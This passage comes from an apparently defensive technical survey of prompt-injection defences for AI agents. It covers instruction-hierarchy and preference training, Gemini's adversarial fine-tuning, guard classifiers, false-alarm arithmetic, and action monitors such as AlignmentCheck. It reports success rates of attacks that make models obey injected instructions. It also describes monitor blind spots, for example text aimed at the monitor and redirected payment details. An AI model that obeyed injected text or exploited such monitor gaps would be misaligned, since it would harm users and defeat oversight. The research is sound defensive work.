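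Each level narrows the choice if it can do so without contradicting the levels above, and otherwise has no effect.

Read literally, this definition allows an injected instruction that is compatible with the user's request, unless a higher level forbids it. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their mail and one email asks the assistant to forward the mail as well. A response that does both satisfies both instructions. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by giving tool results no authority to instruct the model. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for legitimate steps in the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, while the attacker succeeded in 26.3%.

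Guo and colleagues train the main model against an attacking model. Each exercise has a high-ranking instruction that is easy to follow, such as an order to answer in valid JSON (a data format), a slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer. The attacking model writes the message. It tries a message on the model in training, learns whether the answer passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The final message goes into the exercise, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass the check. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder because it tests them against the improving main model. In some exercises a refusal counts as failure, so the main model can't score well by refusing everything.

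This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it respected the ranking. Most of these tests concern conflicts between the system, the developer and the user. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, while its ratings in ordinary chat dropped slightly. OpenAI's separate internal test of agents facing injections was static, and the trained model reached the top of its scale, so the test cannot measure resistance beyond that level.

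Other groups have varied the training method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction ranking to five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and uses ordinary programs to produce the answer each requires, so no model is needed to determine which answer is right.

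All of these methods depend on the labels being correct. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust high-ranking text will also trust an attacker's text if the surrounding program gives it a high rank. OpenClaw loads an agent's saved files as operating rules, so a stranger's message that the agent had copied into those files would receive a high rank. Better hierarchy training could make that attack more effective, since the model would be more likely to obey whatever the file contains.

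### Separate channels and preferred answers

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the input into only two ranks, instructions and data. It separates them with delimiters and trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data, even those that fit the task. Of the trained defences, this comes closest to the two separate inputs that Willison hoped for in 2022. But the separation depends on the model's training, so it isn't guaranteed as it is in a parameterised query.

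*SecAlign* (2024) trains on preferences. The model sees a good and a bad answer to the same input and learns to favour the good one. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) sets out an improved recipe, which starts from an ordinary collection of instructions with accompanying data. Suppose one entry asks for a summary of an email and another asks for a translation of a sentence. The recipe pastes the translation request, with its sentence, into the email at a random position. The model, before any of this training, then does each task separately. Its summary becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and its translation becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. Training minimises the standard loss for learning from preferences:

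$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input with the injection in it, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to summarise and less likely to translate. The random position and the model's own answers are used to protect utility, because they keep the training from changing much besides the response to injections. The finished model takes the same compute to run as before.

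A person trying to break the model is a much harder test than a translation request pasted into an email. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, included a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and the action they had to trigger, and they could revise their text after reading the model's response. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Open-weight models, including SecAlign, were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that neither SecAlign nor separate channels stopped injections that read like part of the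 task.

### How Google hardened Gemini 2.5

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its own automated methods had found, an approach called adversarial fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. The team assembles realistic scenarios in which Gemini handles sensitive information for a user and reads something an outsider wrote.
2. Automated attack methods search for injected instructions that get Gemini to give the information away.
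3. The team pairs each attacked input with the response Gemini should have given, which answers the user's request and ignores the injected instruction.
4. Gemini trains on these pairs along with its other training.

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When Shi and colleagues reran the attack searches against the hardened model, the strongest attack succeeded in 53.6% of cases in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

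The 18% measures how many attacks from an existing collection still work after training. The 94.6%, from the calendar scenario, shows that someone who can query the new model can nearly always find an attack that works. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the adaptive figure is for the best text a search found, but an attacker would also send the best text they had. The hardened model had learned to resist the attacks in the collection and some similar ones, but many different ones remained to be found. Testing only on the fixed set would have suggested that training removed four-fifths of the problem. In 2025, adaptive attacks on twelve published defences exposed similarly optimistic results.

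The training reduced the attacker's success much more in the email scenario than in the calendar scenario. With email, the attacker's best success rate fell from close to 100% against the undefended Gemini 2.0 to little more than half of that. A single average over the two scenarios would have hidden this difference.

The best result came from combining the training with a simple prompt-based defence. When the developers added a warning after the untrusted text, the calendar figure dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. One plausible reason is that the training had taught Gemini how to handle injected instructions, and the warning triggered that behaviour because it came just before the response. This would fit Wallace and colleagues' finding that training and a written ranking sometimes worked best together. A warning is also very easy to add. Still, the 6.2% applies only to the attack methods tested,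 and a better search for attacks could raise it. Google DeepMind writes that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, later did worst of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts on it, and in 16.2% when the agent was operating a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. These rates count every failed experiment as an attempt, so they aren't comparable with Google's, but the ranking is still informative. Google had hardened the model against attempts to steal information in tool use, while the competition covered many other harmful actions, from approving bad code to hiding an urgent email. Training on one kind of attack may not have protected it against the others.

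### Whether more capable models resist better

Shi and colleagues concluded that greater capability does not automatically make a model more secure. A more capable model should be better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in an email, but it is also better at carrying them out, which is partly why the stronger models in the original AgentDojo tests were easier to attack.

In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models did better,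 with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more than capability. Even Opus, the most robust model, failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar view after testing 19 models against a fixed set of attacks. Attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%), and the newer GPT-5.4 fell in between (12.6%). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%, although it tied for the best record on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but that figure is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

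Neither study provides much evidence about models that reason at length before acting. The competition's organisers switched reasoning off for most models, to be fair to those that lacked it. In a later replay of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it, a modest improvement in one model. The organisers planned to run models both ways in the next round. The competition has continued, with its latest round in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

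The newer evidence that reasoning helps is stronger but less direct. *CAVEAT* (2026) placed agents in a simulated shop designed to steer them towards worse purchases, and measured how often they still bought the best item. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and then stopped improving. Newer models also did better at the same low effort, where GPT-5 and its predecessors scored at or near zero. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that skip reasoning to save time. They were vulnerable to false claims planted in the comments on web pages, even though they were built to choose accurately on clean pages.

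A misleading shop or a false comment tests whether an agent can be persuaded to make a bad decision, which is related to but different from obeying an injected instruction. Reasoning probably does help, since the gains in *CAVEAT* are too large to dismiss. But they don't overturn the conclusion of Shi and colleagues, because a developer still has to choose to allow extra time for reasoning, and even at high effort GPT-5.5 bought the best item only about half the time. Reasoning models also need an adaptive test like the one Gemini 2.5 failed in the calendar scenario.

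## Guard models that screen text before the main model reads it

Training makes the main model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but a persistent attacker can often still find one that works. A company that rents its main model may also be unable to retrain it. Developers can add a guard model to screen fetched text without changing the main model.

### Building a classifier

Most guards are small classifiers, and their makers rarely publish the training data, but Li and Liu (2024) published theirs in *InjecGuard*. They combined 20 public datasets of ordinary requests and known attacks. These contained few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. The training set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 containing injections. They used it to train DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model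 with under 200 million parameters that can sort texts into categories but doesn't write replies.

For a text $x$, the trained classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ contains an injection. The guard flags the text if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad P(\text{injection} \mid x) \geq \tau$$

The usual default threshold is 0.5. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text, so a guard's detection rate, the share of injections it flags, means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

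Results for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 show why a guard model's detection rate should be reported with its false-positive rate. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compared models at thresholds where each flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a private English benchmark. The 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks, the 22-million-parameter version caught 88.7%, and the original Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. Yet the original scored slightly higher than the larger new model on AUC, a common summary measure (0.987 compared with 0.980). AUC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. It covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless text to be usable.

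Meta also made the new version's task easier by limiting Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions or imitating the formatting of a system prompt. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe these techniques as repetitive and full of patterns, which suits a small classifier. An email that asks for the user's private messages in ordinary office prose has no such pattern, and LlamaFirewall, the larger package that includes Prompt Guard 2, uses a monitor to detect attacks of that sort. The 97.5% is therefore a detection rate for jailbreak phrasing, and the rate for injections in general could be much lower.

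In Li and Liu's tests, the share of injections that guards caught depended heavily on the attacks. They ran several guards on PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. The open-source detector from the company Protect AI caught 88.5% of the injections in PINT and 8.7% of those in BIPIA. Lakera's own commercial guard caught 96.4% and 12.0%. InjecGuard caught 68.3% of those in BIPIA, but its training data included examples from that benchmark. The three guards also wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of the harmless texts in PINT and 17% to 25% of those in WildGuard, another public benchmark.

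InjecGuard's developers later renamed it PIGuard. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its average accuracy is 30.4% higher than that of the best existing guard. The comparison didn't include Model Armor, a screening service sold by Google Cloud.

### Checking whether a model can still do a known task

Another kind of guard uses a model's vulnerability to injection to detect injected instructions. The program tells a separate model to repeat a random string, the secret key, and to ignore the text that follows, then adds the fetched email. If the model outputs the key, the email probably contains no instruction strong enough to distract it. If the key is missing, the guard flags the email.

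*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method, known-answer detection, the most effective of the detectors it compared. But the method missed injections when the detecting model resisted them and still repeated the key, and some of these injections could still work on the main model.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detecting model to be easier to distract. They set this up as a game between an attacker and a defender:

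$$\min_g \Big[\, \mathbb{E}\, \max_{x_c} \big( -\ell(k, g(s_d \,\|\, x_c)) - \alpha\, \ell(y_e, f(s_t \,\|\, x_c)) \big) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\; \ell(k, g(s_d \,\|\, x_t)) \Big]$$

Here $g$ is the detecting model, $f$ the main model, $k$ the secret key and $s_d$ the instruction to repeat it. The user's request is $s_t$, the clean text is $x_t$, the text with an injection is $x_c$ and the output the attacker wants is $y_e$. The sign $\|$ joins two texts, and $\ell$ measures how far a model's output is from a given answer. In the inner part, the attacker looks for a text that lets the detecting model repeat the key while the main model does what the attacker wants. The defender then adjusts $g$ so that it fails to repeat the key on that text but still repeats it on clean text. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between these aims. Three rounds were enough, and the training took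 about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected samples and 700 clean ones. It missed at most 7% of the injections for any combination of tasks, and wrongly flagged one clean sample. The samples came from seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, so the test included no agents or tool calls.

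In tests with attacks adapted to DataSentinel, where the attacker knew everything about it except the key, it still missed no more than 6% of attacks, with one exception. When the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker wanted to change that answer, it missed 87%. The attacker doesn't need an instruction in this case, because wording that makes the text seem more positive is enough, and it contains nothing for the detecting model to obey. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues more broadly that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that further training can't easily remove.

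### Reading a model's internal activations

A model that has learned to follow instructions must in some way register that a text contains one. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, look for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. They take the activations at the last token of the text, which combine information from everything before it, and apply a simple linear classifier:

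$$P(\text{injection} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

The vector $h(x)$ contains the activations from one layer of the model. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Zou and colleagues trained such a classifier for every layer, using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the best layer was 14. No layer worked well in the version of Llama without instruction training, which supports the idea that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions.

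PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections. These rates are averages over six clean datasets, with about 4,000 texts in total, and eight attack datasets. The largest attack dataset had 4,900 samples for each attack method, and the smallest had 55 samples in total.

In the same tests, Protect AI's detector missed 75.9% of the injections, PIGuard missed 70.2%, and InjecGuard missed 66.3%. InjecGuard had missed only 22.6% in Li and Liu's tests. The choice of attacks probably explains much of this, since each team's guard did well on the kind of injection its developers had in mind. Many of the injections in Zou and colleagues' test sets ask for an ordinary task, such as answering an unrelated question, and the team built PIShield's training examples the same way. The other guards were trained largely on attacks that look hostile.

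Zou and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker had full access to the main model, the detecting model and the classifier. The attacker used an automated search to find wording that would mislead the main model without triggering the guard. The search ran for 100 steps on each of 400 samples. PIShield missed 2% of the resulting texts on one dataset and none on the other three. They suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because an instruction strong enough to redirect the main model is also easier to detect in the activations. This is plausible, but they tried only one search method and ran it briefly. Developers also have little incentive to improve an attack on their own defence, so tests by outsiders are more informative.

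### Panels of several models

A single model asked whether a text contains an injection may settle on an answer too quickly. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tried to prevent this by dividing the job between three roles. One model argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and gives the verdict. They compared this panel with a single model on 5,000 attack emails from a public challenge and on 330 harmless sentences full of suspicious words:

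| Model in every role | Attacks caught, single model | Attacks caught, panel | Harmless flagged, single model | Harmless flagged, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The panel raised fewer false alarms with two of the three models, but with those two it also missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single model is generally the better detector. They think the single model may pick up on signs of an attack that it doesn't put into words, while the judge depends more on explicit arguments. They used only static attacks, and they refined the prompts only for Gemma, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage.

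In *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested two defenses. One uses a coordinating model to screen the user's input, and the other uses a guard to check the main model's answer. They report that none of their attacks succeeded against either defense.

The evidence behind this is thin. Hossain and colleagues used 55 different attacks in 400 runs, and half of those runs had no defence. The main models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B, date from 2022 and 2023, and they resisted 70–80% of the attacks even without a defence. A simple filter that looked for fixed patterns also stopped every attack, but its patterns came from the same collection of attacks. Hossain and colleagues give no false positive rate, and a guard that refused every request would have scored just as well.

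The published results for these guards come from very different tests, some run by the makers and some by other researchers:

| Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 97.5% | 1% (fixed in advance) | Private English benchmark, 2025 |
| Protect AI's detector, tested by Li and Liu | 48.6% | 13.8% | PINT, BIPIA and WildGuard, 2024 |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | The same |
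| PIGuard, tested by Zou and colleagues | 29.8% | 0.7% | The PIShield tests, 2025 |
| DataSentinel | 93% or more | about 0.1% | 35,700 injected and 700 clean samples, 2025 |
| PIShield | 98.6% | 0.5% | About 4,000 clean texts and eight attack datasets, 2025 |
| CourtGuard (Gemma 3 12B) | 73.8% | 26.4% | 5,000 attack emails and 330 suspicious-looking sentences, 2025 |
| Multi-agent pipeline | 100% | not reported | 55 attacks in 200 defended runs, 2025 |

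### False alarms when injections are rare

A guard with a 1% false positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than real ones, because most of the text an agent reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection. A guard that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would catch 95 injections, miss 5, and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 would be real, or about 0.9%.

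In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents with an injection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are real to about 9%. The guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,500 if half the alarms were to be real. Even PIShield's reported rates would give about 5,000 false alarms and 99 real ones.

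The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one document in a hundred contained an injection, about half of this guard's alarms would be real. In a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless texts, 99% would be real, so a guard can do very well on a benchmark and still raise too many false alarms in use. Injections may be even rarer on the open web than in the example. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million, although their search for known phrases would have missed some. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

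The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends a minute reviewing each one, 10,094 alarms take 168 hours, and the reviewer will find almost no injections. If the program silently drops every flagged document, users lose about 10,000 harmless ones. Either response calls for a high threshold. *PIGuard onnx*, a model card for a converted version of PIGuard, recommends 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. But a higher threshold also lets more injections through, sometimes many more, as the original Prompt Guard shows.

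A product can use a lower threshold if false alarms do little harm, for example if the program responds to a flag only by sending the document to a slower, more accurate model. GPT-4o took about 8 seconds per text in Li and Liu's tests. At that speed, checking the 10,094 flagged texts one after another would take 22 hours, and checking the full million would take three months. The second model can clear false alarms, but it would never receive the five injections that the first guard missed.

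Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. DataSentinel raised one false alarm in 700 clean samples, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. To show that a guard wrongly flags fewer than one document in 10,500, testers would need to run it on more than 30,000 clean documents without a false alarm. Those documents would have to resemble the ones the product handles.

### Harmless text that mentions instructions

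Classifiers often learn to rely on individual words as a shortcut. Words such as "ignore" are more common in known attacks than in ordinary requests, so a guard can do well in training by reacting to the word alone. Protect AI's detector flagged a programmer's question about whether they could ignore a warning in their code. Security staff who discuss injection attacks by email would probably trigger such a guard frequently.

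Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure how often guard models flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by how much more common they were in attack datasets than in harmless ones, then had GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers remove words unrelated to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences using one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked them. The original Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences. Protect AI's detector flagged 24% of those with one trigger word and 54% of those with three.

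A guard that raises few false alarms on NotInject may still miss most attacks. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged only 0.3% of the harmless sentences in NotInject, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests. In Wu and Maslowski's tests, Phi-4-mini also flagged very few harmless sentences and missed most of the attack emails.

To correct the shortcut in their own guard, Li and Liu fed the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it wrongly flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. With 2,000 added sentences, the false alarm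 rate fell to 7.4%, but the detection rate dropped to 71.1%.

The guard probably improved less than its NotInject results suggest. Li and Liu kept the NotInject sentences out of the training data, but they generated both sets with the same model, much the same prompt and the same pattern of one to three suspicious words, so the guard may have learned what such sentences look like. Its accuracy on a separate set of difficult harmless texts in PINT rose much less, from 87.9% to 91.2%.

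### Long documents, delay and cost

InjecGuard's classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, which is less than a page. To screen a longer document, a program can cut it into pieces and flag the whole document if the guard flags any piece. Each piece adds a chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-word report makes about 26 pieces, so a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces would wrongly flag about 23% of harmless reports of that length if the errors are independent.

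Zou and colleagues found roughly this effect. InjecGuard wrongly flagged no more than 2% of the texts in each of their four datasets of short texts, but 13% and 33% in the two with long documents, which ran to 10,000 words. PIGuard raised no false alarms on the long documents, but it also missed every injection in them.

DataSentinel flagged every long document, including clean ones. It was trained on short news texts, so length alone may have made the detecting model fail to repeat the key. Its near-zero false positive rate in Liu and colleagues' own tests applies only to short texts. PIShield did much better, with false positive rates of 2% and 0% on the long datasets, but its results varied across models. A version built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama missed 15% of the injections in one of the long datasets.

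Small classifiers add little delay. InjecGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text, and PIShield took about 33. Lakera's commercial guard took 0.7 seconds, and DataSentinel took 1.6 seconds in Liu and colleagues' tests. Wu and Maslowski warn that running a language model locally as a guard can take several seconds. These times come from different hardware, so small differences mean little, but the difference between milliseconds and seconds matters for an agent that opens dozens of pages for one task.

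A program can hide some of the delay by running the guard and the main model at the same time and discarding the answer if the guard flags the text. Wu and Maslowski limit this to systems that don't change anything while the guard is still running. An agent that can send mail would have to wait for the guard's result before acting.

### A passage without the user's request

A classifier such as PIGuard receives a single text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for it, *PIGuard*, lists only the prompt as the expected input. But whether an instruction belongs in an email often depends on what the user asked for.

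An email from the accounts department might ask the reader to pay an attached invoice by Friday. If the user told the assistant to deal with the day's invoices, the request is part of the job. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should report the request without acting on it. If a stranger sent the same email, it could be attempted fraud. A guard that receives only the email's text gives it the same score in all three cases, so no threshold can get all of them right. More training examples don't solve this, because the text doesn't show who sent it or what the user asked for.

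PIShield looks for any instruction in the data, so it may flag legitimate ones. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the boundary between legitimate and injected instructions as often ambiguous. Such a guard suits an assistant that only summarises documents, but it would be a poor fit for a programming agent, which has to read installation guides and bug reports full of instructions.

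Some detectors take the user's request into account. AttentionTracker measures whether the model's attention moves from the user's request to something in the data, and TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads the data. In tests by Zou and colleagues, AttentionTracker missed 55% of injections and TaskTracker missed 32%. Zou and colleagues point out that these methods can fail when the injected instruction is close to the user's task, for example when it asks for a wrong answer to the user's question.

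Better training examples may also help. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a guard on attacks and harmless texts generated to fit particular applications. They report far fewer missed attacks and false alarms on their own tests, and good results on outside benchmarks. Such training could help a guard recognize what is normal in a travel-booking assistant, for example, but it wouldn't give the guard the particular user's request.

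Even when a guard model is given the request, it has to predict what the main model will do with the text, while a monitor can evaluate the action the main model proposes.

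## Monitors that judge what the agent is about to do

Because a monitor judges the proposed action, it can let a failed injection pass. If the main model in the mail example reads the hostile message and only writes the summary, the monitor has no harmful action to block.

What a monitor can catch depends on what the developer lets it read, and so does the attacker's chance of misleading it. If the monitor reads the hostile email, it can find out why the agent wants to send something, but the attacker can put a line for the monitor in the same email. Without the email, the monitor is harder to mislead but has less to go on. Four designs settle this differently:

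| Monitor | User's request | Fetched data | Agent's earlier steps | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved data classifier (Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | No | Full response |
| User instruction classifier (Google DeepMind) | Yes | No | No | Full response |
| AlignmentCheck (Meta) | Yes | No | Yes | Full call, with the agent's reasoning |
| User Alignment Critic (Google Chrome) | Yes | No | No | A description only |

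### The fetched data and the response

Shi and colleagues tested the retrieved data classifier on Gemini. This separate model reads the fetched email and the main model's response, and checks whether the response follows instructions in the email. In the mail example, the email asks for the private messages to go to a certain address and the response would send them there, so the classifier should answer yes, and the program can withhold the call. They measured only the classifier's verdicts, leaving the developer to decide what happens after a yes.

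The researchers first found attack texts that worked on an undefended Gemini 2.0, then switched the monitor on. The attacker wanted a passport number written into a calendar entry, and an attack counted as successful if it achieved this and the monitor missed it. The best text from one search method still succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 37.6% and 0.4% for the best texts from the other two. The monitor's performance evidently depended heavily on the attacker's wording.

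False alarms were a bigger problem in earlier trials on Gemini 1.5, where the monitor also received the system prompt and the conversation. The monitor was ShieldGemma, a Google model trained to detect content that breaks safety policies. It detected at least 95% of the attacks on the Pro version, but it also flagged 31.1% of harmless email summaries on that version and 82.1% on the smaller Flash version. The harmless emails were spam, and Shi and colleagues think they resembled what ShieldGemma had learned to flag, so a model trained specifically on injections might do much better.

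The design has two weaknesses that better training may not remove. The monitor reads the attacker's text, so an email can contain one instruction for the main model and another for the monitor, as in Marco Buono's counterexample from 2022. The monitor also has no access to the user's request, so it would probably flag a correct response when the user had told the assistant to follow the instructions in an email.

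### The request and the response

The same team's user instruction classifier instead reads the user's request and the main model's response, after the program removes all untrusted data. It judges whether the response would be plausible if the agent had seen only the request. If the user asked for a summary of their mail, a call that forwards the mail would not be plausible, so the monitor can flag it without reading the hostile message.

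This monitor was the strongest of the eight defences that Shi and colleagues compared. With it on, the best text from each search method succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and it remained effective when the searches adapted to it. Google then used the classifier to prepare training data for Gemini 2.5, discarding any example answer in which the model had tried to follow the injected instruction.

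But the test was close to the easiest case for this design. The user asked only for a summary of a meeting invitation, and the attack needed the agent to change the calendar, which no summary requires. Shi and colleagues also describe a case the monitor may miss, in which the user asks the assistant to read their mail and forward anything about work to their work account. An injected instruction changes the destination to the attacker's address. The proposed call still forwards mail, as the user asked, and the monitor has nothing to check the destination against unless the request included the work address.

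The monitor can also make the opposite mistake and flag a legitimate call that looks unrelated to the request. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so the 0.4% shows that the monitor stops attacks but not whether people could work with it.

### The agent's record of steps

AlignmentCheck, the monitor in Meta's LlamaFirewall package, also reads the steps leading up to an action. Each time the agent chooses an action, a large language model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls (the trace), and the chosen action. It doesn't receive the tools' results. LlamaFirewall cuts the trace to a fixed length, so the monitor may lose the early steps of a long task.

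The monitor judges whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It writes down what it observes and infers, then answers true or false. An answer of true stops the agent before the action runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that the agent's reasoning makes this easier to judge because agents often state why they are doing something, for example that a website told them to transfer money.

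In one of their recorded runs, the user asked the agent to visit the websites of two colleagues, Dora and Eve, and send each of them feedback. The agent first fetched Dora's site, and the monitor allowed it. The agent then fetched a site the user hadn't mentioned, and the monitor flagged the call. The flag was correct, because the agent was following an injected instruction. But the monitor could not read Dora's page. If the page had said only that her site had moved to a new address, the agent's second call could have looked the same.

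On AgentDojo, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the monitor, AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%. Utility fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so the monitor stopped about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs of ten models, all with the same style of attack. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged any step of the run. A flag raised after the harmful call had run would also count, so the 2.9% may be slightly too low.

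They also built a benchmark with 300 harmless scenarios and 300 containing injections of seven kinds. Maverick detected over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Smaller models raised many more false alarms. In one published example, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tried, gave the right verdict for the wrong reason: it flagged the agent's ordinary product search and missed the injected task. The monitor therefore has to be a large model, which adds cost and delay at every step. In the recorded run with Dora's website, the two verdicts took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

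AlignmentCheck is likely to miss an attack that stays close to the user's goal. Its instructions are to allow an action when in doubt and to allow anything related to the goal, even indirectly. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices in their inbox, and an injected instruction supplies a different account number for one of them. The trace shows that the agent read the mail and is now paying an invoice. The monitor has not read the invoice, so it can't detect the wrong number.

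### A description of the action

Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that can browse and click on the user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, which monitors this agent. The agent's main model, called the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. The critic is a separate Gemini model that receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. It checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and it can only approve or veto the action.

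After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which can propose a different action or, after repeated failures, hand control back to the user. This disrupts the user less than AlignmentCheck's immediate stop, because a single false alarm may delay the task only briefly. But if the injected text is still in the planner's input and the planner is still following it, the planner can try the attack again, this time with information about why the previous attempt failed.

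Parker presents the critic's lack of context as acceptable because its job is simpler than the planner's. He claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly, so it might still do so indirectly, through the planner. He also doesn't list which details of an action count as metadata, though the critic's decision can depend on them. Suppose the user asks the agent to answer a customer's question by email, but the "customer" is an attacker whose message tells the agent to include private correspondence in the reply. The reply goes to the person the user named, and only its body shows that something is wrong, so a critic that didn't receive the body would have no reason to reject it.

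The critic was still in use in August 2026, when Berschadski (2026) described it in *Future Mode Part 2* as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, alongside limits on which sites the agent may use. Neither he nor Parker gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so the case for the critic rests on its design and on test results for similar monitors, such as the user instruction classifier.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

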